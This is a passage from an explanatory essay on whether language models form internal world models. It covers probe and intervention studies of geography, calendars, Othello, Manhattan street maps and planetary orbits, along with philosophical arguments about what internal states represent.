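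The probe used the same weights for every country, which suggests that Llama-2's activations have directions that correspond roughly to "farther north" and "farther east" within very different countries. This is better evidence for a map in the middle sense than the headline score is, although nested memberships in provinces and regions could also produce some of this result.

The map fails at the scale of continents. Barenholtz held out each of five continents in turn, and every representation predicted locations less accurately than guessing the average. Llama-2's R-squared was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. With the Americas held out, its median error in longitude was over 150 degrees, enough to move New York to India. For historical figures, he held out each of five long periods in turn. The language models kept a little accuracy, with an R-squared of 0.19 for Llama-2 and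 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors fell below zero.

Gurnee and Tegmark got their more encouraging result by leaving out single countries. Most of these have neighbors in the data, and it is easier to locate places that lie between known ones than places in a hemisphere where none are known.

The way a model receives locations also affects how well it describes places missing from its training data. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained three open models on descriptions of locations in Los Angeles and London, taken from Airbnb listings, and withheld whole areas of each city. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best at reproducing descriptions they had seen, but models that received each location as a vector designed to change smoothly across space did better in the withheld areas.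 Written coordinates represent distance poorly, because two nearby points can differ in several tokens while two distant ones share many.

### The same baseline for pain and emotion

Researchers have used similar methods to look for a model's representations of feelings. Misreading a probe has more serious consequences here because some readers take the results as evidence of sentience. Valen Tagliabue, Leonard Dung and Cameron Berg reported a "pain axis" in 25 open models. They took the average activation for painful sentences, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and subtracted the average for control sentences, including frightening and sad ones. The resulting direction separated new painful sentences from controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00. AUC is the probability that a random painful sentence scores higher than a random control, so 0.5 is chance.

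Barenholtz repeated the procedure with averaged static vectors and got 0.85 to 0.88. A reviewer's test with simple features such as keywords had reached only 0.73, which had seemed to rule out vocabulary as the explanation. Static vectors also reproduced a subtler finding, that injuries described as painless score well below painful ones. They were much worse at distinguishing pain from intense positive experiences (0.66 to 0.71), which the language models could do in every case.

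The emotion results follow the same pattern. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling various emotions, with instructions never to name the emotion or use a synonym, and found directions in the model's activations that identify the emotion. Those stories aren't public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories on 12 emotions that another researcher had generated with the same instructions but a different model. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the held-out stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. Without the word "desperate", a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is about to be arrested still conveys desperation. Using only the static vector for the emotion's name, without training on any stories, identified the right emotion 28% to 33% of the time.

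These comparisons undermine the inference that if a probe can read something from a model, the model has a concept of it beyond word associations. They don't show that the concept is missing. Both original studies also reported that adding the directions to a model's activations changed its behavior, a test that can't be run on a static embedding because it has no behavior. Averaged vectors also can't track a quantity that changes between stories with almost the same wording, because the average barely changes. Barenholtz tested nothing larger than Llama-2-7B, so bigger models may do better within countries or on held-out continents.

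### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why counts of neighboring words contain a map of places at all. The same explanation covers years and months. In language models, the vectors for the months form a circle and those for the years form a curve. Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes in static embeddings computed from Wikipedia, where word counts are the only possible source of these shapes.

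Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j occur near each other, here within 16 words, with closer pairs counting more. Let P_i and P_j be the words' overall frequencies. If the words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The co-occurrence matrix M records how far each pair departs from that:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

The entry is 0 for a pair that meets as often as chance predicts, 2/3 for a pair that meets twice as often, and −2/3 for one that meets half as often. Embedding methods such as word2vec in effect look for vectors whose dot products come as close as possible to these entries. (The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers.)

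Suppose the association between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. March and May would then be as strongly associated as September and November, and December and January as strongly as June and July. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and find that it describes Wikipedia well, with the association weakening roughly exponentially as the gap grows.

In a simpler invented example, the entry is 0.6 for a month with itself and drops by 0.2 for each month of separation, down to −0.6 for months half a year apart. If each vector can have only two numbers, the best fit places the twelve months 30 degrees apart on a circle with a radius of about 0.705. The dot product of two months on that circle is 0.705² × cos(30° × months apart).

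| Months apart | Entry in the matrix | Dot product on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| 5 | −0.4 | −0.43 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −0.50 |

The circle fits these entries better than any other two-dimensional arrangement, and rotating or reflecting it doesn't change the fit. It fits best because each row of the matrix is the previous row shifted by one month. The best coordinates for such a matrix are always waves, and the two numbers in each vector are the cosine and sine of a wave that repeats once a year. Longer vectors can include faster waves, which correct the remaining error. In real embeddings, the next waves bend the circle into a saddle shape.

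Years work in much the same way, except that the sequence from 1700 to 2020 doesn't repeat, so the curve stays open. For places, the waves run across a surface. Karkada and colleagues computed the pattern that would result if the association between two US states depended only on the distance between them. They found similar gradual variation across the country in static embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

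The theory also explains why linear probes succeed. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of waves can approximate a steadily rising quantity such as latitude. Each additional wave reduces the error. Halving the squared error eventually takes twice as many waves when the probe predicts years, and four times as many when it predicts positions on a map.

Curvature may also explain why probes fail on held-out continents. If places lie on a curved sheet, a probe fitted to one part of it will be inaccurate elsewhere. On the circle of months, for example, a probe that numbers January to April correctly would be badly off by autumn, because the circle turns back while the month numbers keep rising.

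The circle of months is in one way better evidence than Gurnee and Tegmark's map, because Karkada and colleagues found it with principal component analysis, which uses no labels and picks out the directions along which vectors vary most. Nobody supplied the order of the months, so Newman's objection that a researcher can always find some matching relation has little force here. Both language models and static embeddings have an informational map of the calendar, in the middle sense.

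Karkada and colleagues found that the months still form a circle in the right order when embeddings are computed without data on how often two months occur together, as in "from March to May". They describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but they actually edited the matrix, setting every entry for a pair of months to 0, the value for unrelated words. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The dot products between the months came close to the erased entries.

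The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". Many words depend on the season, so the yearly wave runs through much of the matrix and grows stronger with the number of such words. Erasing 144 entries hardly affects it. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

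The shapes are also distorted in places. In static embeddings, "May" lies off the circle because the word is also a verb. In Gemma, this distortion fades from layer to layer if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, an example of what a language model adds to word counts. The curve of the years has kinks at the two world wars, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the large number of Wikipedia articles about the wars.

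### Maps drawn from outputs

Some researchers draw maps without examining a model's internal states. In *How does a blind model see the Earth*, Henry Bass (2025) sampled points across the globe, usually two degrees apart, gave a model the coordinates of one point at a time, and asked whether that point was land or water. Each pixel's shade shows the relative probabilities of the two answers. Bass avoided asking for a drawing because a model might produce a standard picture that has little to do with what it can work out about particular locations.

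The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with half a billion weights, answered "land" everywhere. The next size up put most of the land in the northeast. The model with 7 billion weights drew rough blobs where Eurasia, the Americas and Oceania should be, and the largest models from several companies drew recognizable continents. Training after the first stage also affected the maps, and a version of one Qwen model specialized for programming drew a much worse map than the general version.

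Readers objected that Wikipedia is full of coordinates, so the models might just be recalling them. Bass replied that recall should produce spots of land around well-known cities, whereas small models drew large smooth blobs. This is a fair argument against pure recall, though a model could also produce smooth blobs by guessing from the nearest coordinates it remembers. One map had a cross-shaped pattern where latitude and longitude were the same number, which reflects the digits and not the Earth. The errors also can't show that a model lacks geographical knowledge, since many people could sketch Africa but not say what lies at 14° south, 22° east.

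Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search engines. Their method needs far fewer labels than a probe. They took two pairs of places from opposite ends of a scale, subtracted one vector in each pair from the other, and added the differences to get an axis. They then ranked other places by how closely their vectors align with it. With a Google model, the method put about 90% of pairs of places in the right order for longitude and about 81% for latitude. An axis from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan also ordered the cities along it well, which hints that the model may represent longitude as a loop after all. The method placed the Statue of Liberty far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas around the world or because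 "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

For time, Feuerstein and colleagues used State of the Union speeches and several years of daily news. The axes ordered texts well between the dates used to define the axes, but not beyond those dates. The researchers infer that the vectors track changes in what people were writing about rather than an abstract scale of time. Some of the ordering remained when they masked years, events and people's names, though they call this result preliminary.

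### A map of the world or of writing about the world

These findings could mean either that a language model maps how people use words, with the resemblance to geography as a by-product, or that it maps the world through word use, because the world has shaped how people write.

The static-embedding baseline doesn't favor either reading, because both accept that the information reaches the model through word associations. Barenholtz himself says that the language models' remaining advantage could be a richer record of associations or something of a different kind. When Gurnee and Tegmark originally framed the choice as one between statistics and the real world, they assumed that the statistics would be superficial. The work on the months suggests that they needn't be. In the model that Karkada and colleagues use to explain the surviving circle, the common cause of the pattern is a fact about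 the world, the time of year. It affects which words people write, and embeddings recover it from those words.

The errors show where the model's information came from, but not necessarily what the vectors represent. Wherever the writing differs from the world, the vectors follow the writing, as with the verb "may", the crowded war years and the shifting location of the Statue of Liberty. This seems to favor the first reading, but a chart drawn from sailors' reports contains the sailors' mistakes and is still a chart of the coast.

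Barenholtz suggests testing places whose location differs from what their names and the words that usually appear near them would imply. Cayenne, for example, is a French-speaking city in South America that uses the euro. If the vectors placed it near France, they would reflect vocabulary rather than geography. Correct placement would be harder to interpret, because texts about Cayenne also mention Suriname and Brazil.

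Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. The same kind of word statistics that puts Dresden near Warsaw can therefore map a place that doesn't exist. So if the vectors for real cities are a map of Europe, that must be due not only to the statistics but also to the fact that Dresden's location affects how people write about it.

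The readings differ most clearly on what counts as a mistake. The curve of the years has kinks at the world wars. These are distortions if the curve is a map of history, since 1943 lasted as long as 1953, but accurate if it is a map of writing, because people have written that much more about the wars.

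## Whether the model uses these structures and whether they are coherent

The experiments on BERT showed that a model may not use information that a probe can find. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, one for a city's population and one for its latitude, and the next layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0. A probe can recover the latitude perfectly, but changing the latitude would not change any prediction. Real layers seldom contain exact zeros, but their weights can have much the same effect. A piece of information may also affect the model's answer to one question and not another.

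A probe could read an intersection's coordinates almost perfectly from the network trained on Manhattan streets, but *World Modeling in Transformers* doesn't show that the network uses them. Settling that would require changing the coordinates represented inside the network and checking whether its output changes.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. The legal moves therefore depend on discs all over the board, and one move can change the color of many discs.

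For *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a GPT-style network only on lists of moves such as E3, D3, C4. (Li later helped write the definition of a world model discussed earlier.) The network was given no rules or board, so the names of the squares were arbitrary symbols to it. After training, it made illegal moves 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before, according to *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, Li's article about the work for a wider audience in The Gradient.

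The researchers then fitted a small nonlinear network, or probe, for each of the 64 squares to read from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes fitted to a network with random weights. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work too, if the labels mark which discs belong to the player about to move instead of which are black. A probe may therefore fail only because its labels describe the information differently from how the model represents it.

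To test whether the network used the board, Li and his colleagues changed its activations so that, for example, E6 counted as white instead of black. They compared the moves the network then predicted with the legal moves on the altered board, and found an average error of 0.12 squares. The method worked equally well for boards that no game can produce, such as one with two separate blocks of discs.

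A reader of Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* objected that a list of moves determines the board, so finding the board in the activations might only restate the statistics of the moves. This is a reasonable objection to the probes, but it is much weaker against the impossible boards, because no list of moves leads to them. Later layers evidently compute legal moves from the board in the activations.

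*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that found an Othello network works out the board with "bags of heuristics." A programmer would instead write one procedure that looks along all eight directions from each new disc. One heuristic might mark B4 as empty until B4 appears in the list of moves, and another might flip the disc on C4 when a particular pattern surrounds it. Enough of these rules can cover nearly every position in ordinary play and still fail on an unusual one. Li and colleagues accept that the network relies on brittle heuristics as well as its world model, so the world model explains only part of its behavior.

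### Turning a country into its capital

Othello-GPT had only one small world to learn, but in models trained on ordinary text, researchers usually test one relation at a time. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) followed GPT2-Medium, a small model from 2019, as it answered a question about the capital of Poland. They applied the model's output vectors after every layer to see which word it would produce if it stopped there. The word was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. In layer 19, the component that processes each position separately had added a vector, v.

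They saved v and inserted it into a text that had nothing to do with capitals, the words "table mug free China" repeated over and over. The model would normally continue the pattern with "China". When v replaced that component's output in layers 18 to 23, the model produced "Beijing". Roughly speaking,

activation for "Poland" + v ≈ activation for "Warsaw"

activation for "China" + v ≈ activation for "Beijing"

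On a list of 248 countries and territories, the intervention raised the right capital's average rank from about tenth to third, and put it first in 21.3% of cases. It had no real effect in about 37% of cases. Usually the country's name remained the top prediction, though the model once gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations between rarely mentioned countries and their capitals. Names that the tokenizer splits into pieces caused further failures. A vector for capitalizing words put the right word first in 53.5% of cases, and one for past tenses did so in only 7.8%.

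The method worked only for relations with a single right answer, and it had a smaller effect on capitals in GPT-J, a larger model. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) did get GPT-J to produce capitals in ordinary sentences by adding a country-to-capital vector. For example, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands, you think of" with "Amsterdam".

Static embeddings were already known to have such regularities, and these experiments show that a language model can use one to produce an answer. But pairing countries with capitals requires no information about where either is, so the experiments don't test whether a model uses its map of places.

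### Left, right and behind

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights short descriptions of scenes, such as one with a cup above a table and a book to the cup's left. Linear probes recovered the spatial relations almost perfectly.

The vectors for these relations also seemed to combine like directions in space. After the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right" was about 7 degrees from the vector for "diagonally above and right", but in the full activations the angle was 67 degrees. This geometry therefore describes only a small part of what the activations contain.

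For the intervention, Tehenan and colleagues asked the model where an object was and added the vector for one relation just before it answered. The answer matched the added relation in all 100 trials each for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 79 for "right", 62 for "in front of" and 5 for "behind", or 74.3% overall. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it consists of several tokens, but that doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did much worse.

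Even the perfect scores are hard to interpret. The model only had to name a direction, so a vector could pass the test by making the word "left" more likely, without moving anything in an internal scene. A harder test would be to move the cup in that scene and then ask the model about the book beside it.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, avoids this difficulty by changing an intermediate concept that the answer depends on but that the output doesn't include. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

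To swap "spider" and "ant" in the model's activations, the researchers first computed a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector measures how small changes to an activation affect the chance that the model will produce that token, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. The vectors pick out representations that the model could put into words if a question called for it. The researchers then measured how strongly the activation pointed along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation unchanged.

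In 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then finds the number of legs. If the animal swap worked because the vector for "spider" contains a little of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

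A single swap could also change several answers. When the researchers replaced France with China, the model gave China's capital, language and continent in answer to three different prompts. This is a little like moving a dot on a map, which changes its distance from every other dot. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Country swaps were the most reliable, and number swaps were among the least.

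The study also contains an unusually clear case of information that can be read from a model's activations but that the model doesn't always use. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish without naming the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the activations whatever the task was. When they replaced it with "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, and the franc instead of the peseta as the currency before the euro. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have relied on other information about the language.

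Probes can therefore detect a lot of information that has little effect on the model's answers. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the researchers built a vector for that step without using their token vectors. They then split it into a part that a few token vectors could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers held the first part fixed.

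### Manhattan from turn-by-turn directions

A map also has to be coherent. If two routes lead to the same corner, the same turns must be possible after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using taxi rides between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2 only on sequences of directions, each beginning with the start and destination. Some networks learned from shortest routes and others from random walks.

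The networks did very well by the usual measures. Almost every next turn they proposed was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

But checking whether a model's next moves are legal can be a very weak test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and a thousand rows, played until the board is full. Because columns are rarely full, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in over 99% of positions.

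They therefore tested longer continuations. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. In the merging test, two routes end at the same intersection with the same destination, so the network should accept the same continuations after both. It scores 1 for the pair if it does and 0 if it accepts some continuation after only one of them. In the separating test, the two routes lead to different situations, and some continuations are legal after only one. Two scores compare these real differences with the ones the network makes:

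recall = real differences that the network makes / all real differences

precision = real differences that the network makes / all differences it makes

| Routes used in training | Legal next turn | Merging | Separating: precision | Separating: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

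Next, Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the city that the directions implied. They collected routes for 6,400 pairs of intersections and added false streets only when a route couldn't otherwise be drawn. Even the map from the network trained on random walks had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and many streets that would have to pass over others. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and got a map much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network didn't have a correct map that it occasionally failed to follow.

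Detours reduced the share of valid routes, especially for the network trained on shortest routes. When the researchers replaced about 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share fell from 99% to 69%. At 10%, it fell to 8%. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three turns in four with random legal ones, and 51% of the time when they used the legal turns it ranked lowest instead.

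The same contrast appeared in Othello. A network trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and still worked when the researchers forced moves on it. One trained on championship games failed to merge most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and it failed immediately under forced moves. Good players avoid most of the positions that the rules allow, so their games probably reveal less about the rules.

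Vafa and colleagues also gave eight general language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that specified the full arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it accepted the same further clues in only 21% of cases. The best model, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion weights, did so in 53%. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current models can do.

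### A good map and a lost driver

In September 2026, *World Modeling in Transformers* disputed the conclusion about the network trained on random walks. The paper found a distinct vector inside the same network for nearly every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, the researchers could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy.

They also "teleported" the taxi. They chose two intersections, each one move from the destination but in different directions, and replaced the vector for the taxi's actual position with the vector for the other intersection. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then made the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never made that turn without the change, and made it in only 8% of cases when they used random intersections. In a further test, they inserted the vector for an intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which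 intersection became more active next. This was the correct intersection for 76.6% of streets. So the network contains a largely accurate street map and uses it.

The network makes illegal turns when it loses track of the taxi's position. It packs 4,516 intersection vectors into a small part of its activations, so they overlap. When the signal for the taxi's position is weak, a different intersection can become the most active one, and the network chooses a turn that is legal there. That turn is often legal at the taxi's real position too, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar vectors. The illegal turns occur mainly in long rides that are still far from their destination, which made up 0.1% of the situations in training but 5.4% of those in the test. The control by Vafa and colleagues spread its errors evenly over the routes, so it didn't reproduce this clustering.

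Strengthening the position signal after every move increased the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of its position therefore accounts for much of the network's trouble. But the merging score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so even with the stronger signal, the network often treated two routes to the same corner differently.

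The reply also leaves the criticism of the other networks intact. The network trained on shortest routes was very good at finding them, but the researchers could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections in it. A network can have either skill at a familiar task or a coherent map of the city without the other.

Other researchers have tried to train models with better maps. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task, though it also changed the test to exclude trips that required more planning than those in training. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict several moves at once. This brought the activations for routes to the same place closer together, but it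 could create false connections. In an example with only two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E, training on two steps strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data. This happened because C and D both lead to E, and the training signal rewarded the shared destination regardless of the step in between.

### Planets without gravity

In a 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions had an R-squared above 0.9999.

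Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the network further on a few examples of this force, then tested its predictions of the rest. The predictions were poor, although a few examples should have been enough if the network's orbit predictions already relied on masses and distances. A program that searches for a formula to fit the predicted forces found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When a simple method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, its results led to Newton's law every time.

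A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in mid-2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, along with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor. However, the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognize this before knowing Newton's laws could help them.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the orbit network's failure to two features of its design. One was how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighboring intervals are close together. It learned this only roughly, with an R-squared of 0.86, and it could hardly compute a force without accurate distances.

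The other was how much of the past the network could use. Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, with some noise added so that small errors wouldn't build up. With 100 past positions available, the activations encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (an R-squared of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it was the other way round. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse, but over a short time step they are enough for Newton's method:

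next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it toward the sun. To get the acceleration, the network needs the force.

So a network that hasn't learned Newton's law may have learned something closer to Kepler's, which describes the shape of orbits without explaining it. Failing to find one particular world model is weak evidence that there is none. But Liu and colleagues only used probes and didn't intervene to check whether their networks relied on either the ellipse or the force. Their setup was also simpler than the original.

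### From maps to simulators

Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces can be used to answer different kinds of questions. Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that starts with a table of memorized answers. Next comes a map, which can show which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where they will be tomorrow. Predicting what would happen to the earth's orbit if the sun were 5% heavier requires a simulator that includes the causes of motion.

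Mitchell places the geography found in activations at the level of the map. She compares a language model's ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery, and knew of little evidence for detailed simulators. Even the network that encodes Newton's force isn't a detailed simulator by this standard. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, so the network could not learn what a heavier sun would do. It was also less accurate over many steps than the networks that fitted ellipses, so better prediction isn't always a sign of a better simulator.

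The Manhattan network has vectors for intersections, which favor legal turns, and a kind of compass, which favors turns toward the destination. When the researchers removed the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. Neither mechanism requires the network to simulate a route in advance, because it can choose each turn from its current position and a rough direction.

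*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides some evidence that models look further ahead. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night" and had it complete the couplet. At the start of the second line, its activations already contained "fight", and the line ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended with "morning light". The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, so the model was choosing words to suit an ending it hadn't yet written.

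Claude Opus 4.5 also carried out a short calculation step by step. When it was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, its activations contained 21, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49. Further interventions confirmed that these were the layers where each number mattered. A simulation needs a sequence of intermediate results, but simulating a street or a solar system also requires rules for how each state leads to the next.

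Giving a model a ready-made simulator doesn't ensure that it will plan well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), AI agents that process images and text could use a simulator to preview the results of their actions in tasks such as the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They generally did worse when required to use it than when it was optional. Even when instructed to consult it before every action, GPT-5 never used it in some episodes.

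## What the internal states are about

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system with access only to text cannot learn what the text means. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers A in B's place, with messages much like B's. The octopus may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal with them.

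The octopus could still have a good map in the middle sense. If A and B write enough about the layout of their islands, the relations among the octopus's internal states may come to match it, much as word counts partly match the map of Europe. The octopus may even use this match to choose its replies, but that doesn't settle whether the states are about the islands or only about the signals. They form an "informational map" in the strong sense only if they are about the islands, because otherwise they can't be wrong about them.

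### The premise about contact

Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that the argument is most persuasive if we assume that a state can represent a thing only through causal or informational contact with it. The argument also assumes that text doesn't provide the right kind of contact. Both assumptions can be disputed.

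Williams asks whether structural correspondence could replace contact. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that text provides enough contact. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A model that learns about uranium from text is connected to it through people in the same way. Williams objects that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby.

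Bender and Koller asked whether such a system understands language, and understanding requires more than representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of neurons in the visual cortex, which may represent edges without understanding anything about them. A model's states could likewise be about Dresden even if the model understands nothing.

### Information, use and error

A probe can show that an activation carries information, and an intervention can show that the model uses it. According to Millière and Buckner, theories that try to explain representation in scientific terms have converged on two corresponding conditions for a state to represent a feature. The state must reliably carry information about the feature (the information condition), and that information must guide what the system does (the use condition), so that altering the state changes the system's behavior in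 a way that fits what the state supposedly represents.

These conditions don't yet explain how a state can be wrong. A representation has to be capable of error, or representing something would be no different from merely reacting to it. Suppose flies trigger a state in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap its tongue, and bees sometimes trigger it too. If the state is about whatever triggers it, it is about flies or bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. The same would be true of anything else that triggered the state, such as a drifting seed.

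Theories in this tradition usually solve the problem by appealing to function, an approach philosophers call teleosemantics. A heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped earlier animals survive. Similarly, the frog's state has the function of indicating flies if frogs with that state survived by catching flies. A frog that snaps at a bee is then mistaken. Learning can play the same role as evolution if it preserves the states that help with a task, and for some artifacts the designers' intentions may determine the function.

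Once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness, researchers can test whether a model's error comes from an incorrect internal state. Millière and Buckner describe how this would work for grammar. In their example, a model reads a sentence with a singular subject but writes a plural verb. If a probe reads "plural" from the activation, the researchers shift the activation until the probe reads "singular", without changing other information. If the model then writes a singular verb, they have evidence that its internal state was wrong about the subject and that this caused the error. If the probe read "singular" from the start, the fault probably lies in how the model used the information.

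In the work on the Manhattan network, strengthening the signal for the taxi's true position made illegal turns rarer, which comes close to such a test. However, the test can't determine what would make a state correct, because that depends on whether the state represents the world or how people write about it.

### When the capital moves

A match between a model's states and the world can be a coincidence or a by-product of another match. For example, the states for color words may match how people use those words, which in turn matches how colors look. The model might then rely only on the match with usage. To find out which match the model relies on, Williams asks whether its later processing responds to the relations among the states, and whether its success depends on how well those relations match a particular domain.

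Williams calls the first requirement causal sensitivity and illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. If neurons differed in color, their colors might happen to mirror relations among things in the environment. The colors would still represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. Language models may meet this requirement in some cases. In the experiment by Merullo and colleagues, the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" could also turn "China" into "Beijing", so a model may be computing answers from the offset between two vectors. Williams presents this reading as somewhat speculative and says that each kind of relation needs its own evidence.

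The second requirement is success relevance. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain uses the distances between its activity patterns, the asteroids have nothing to do with why the frog catches flies.

What counts as success for a language model depends on its task, which isn't obvious. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model trained before the move answers "Warsaw". The same activations and answer count as a failure if the model's task is to name the capital, but as a success if its task is to predict what people write.

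Williams, following Shea, decides which task the model is performing by looking at the history that made its behavior persist. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit survived because those things were usually flies, so catching something else counts as failure. For a language model, the relevant history is its training. Pre-training rewards only matching the text, so success means predicting the likely next token. When people rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, false answers score lower because they are false, so truth becomes part of the task.

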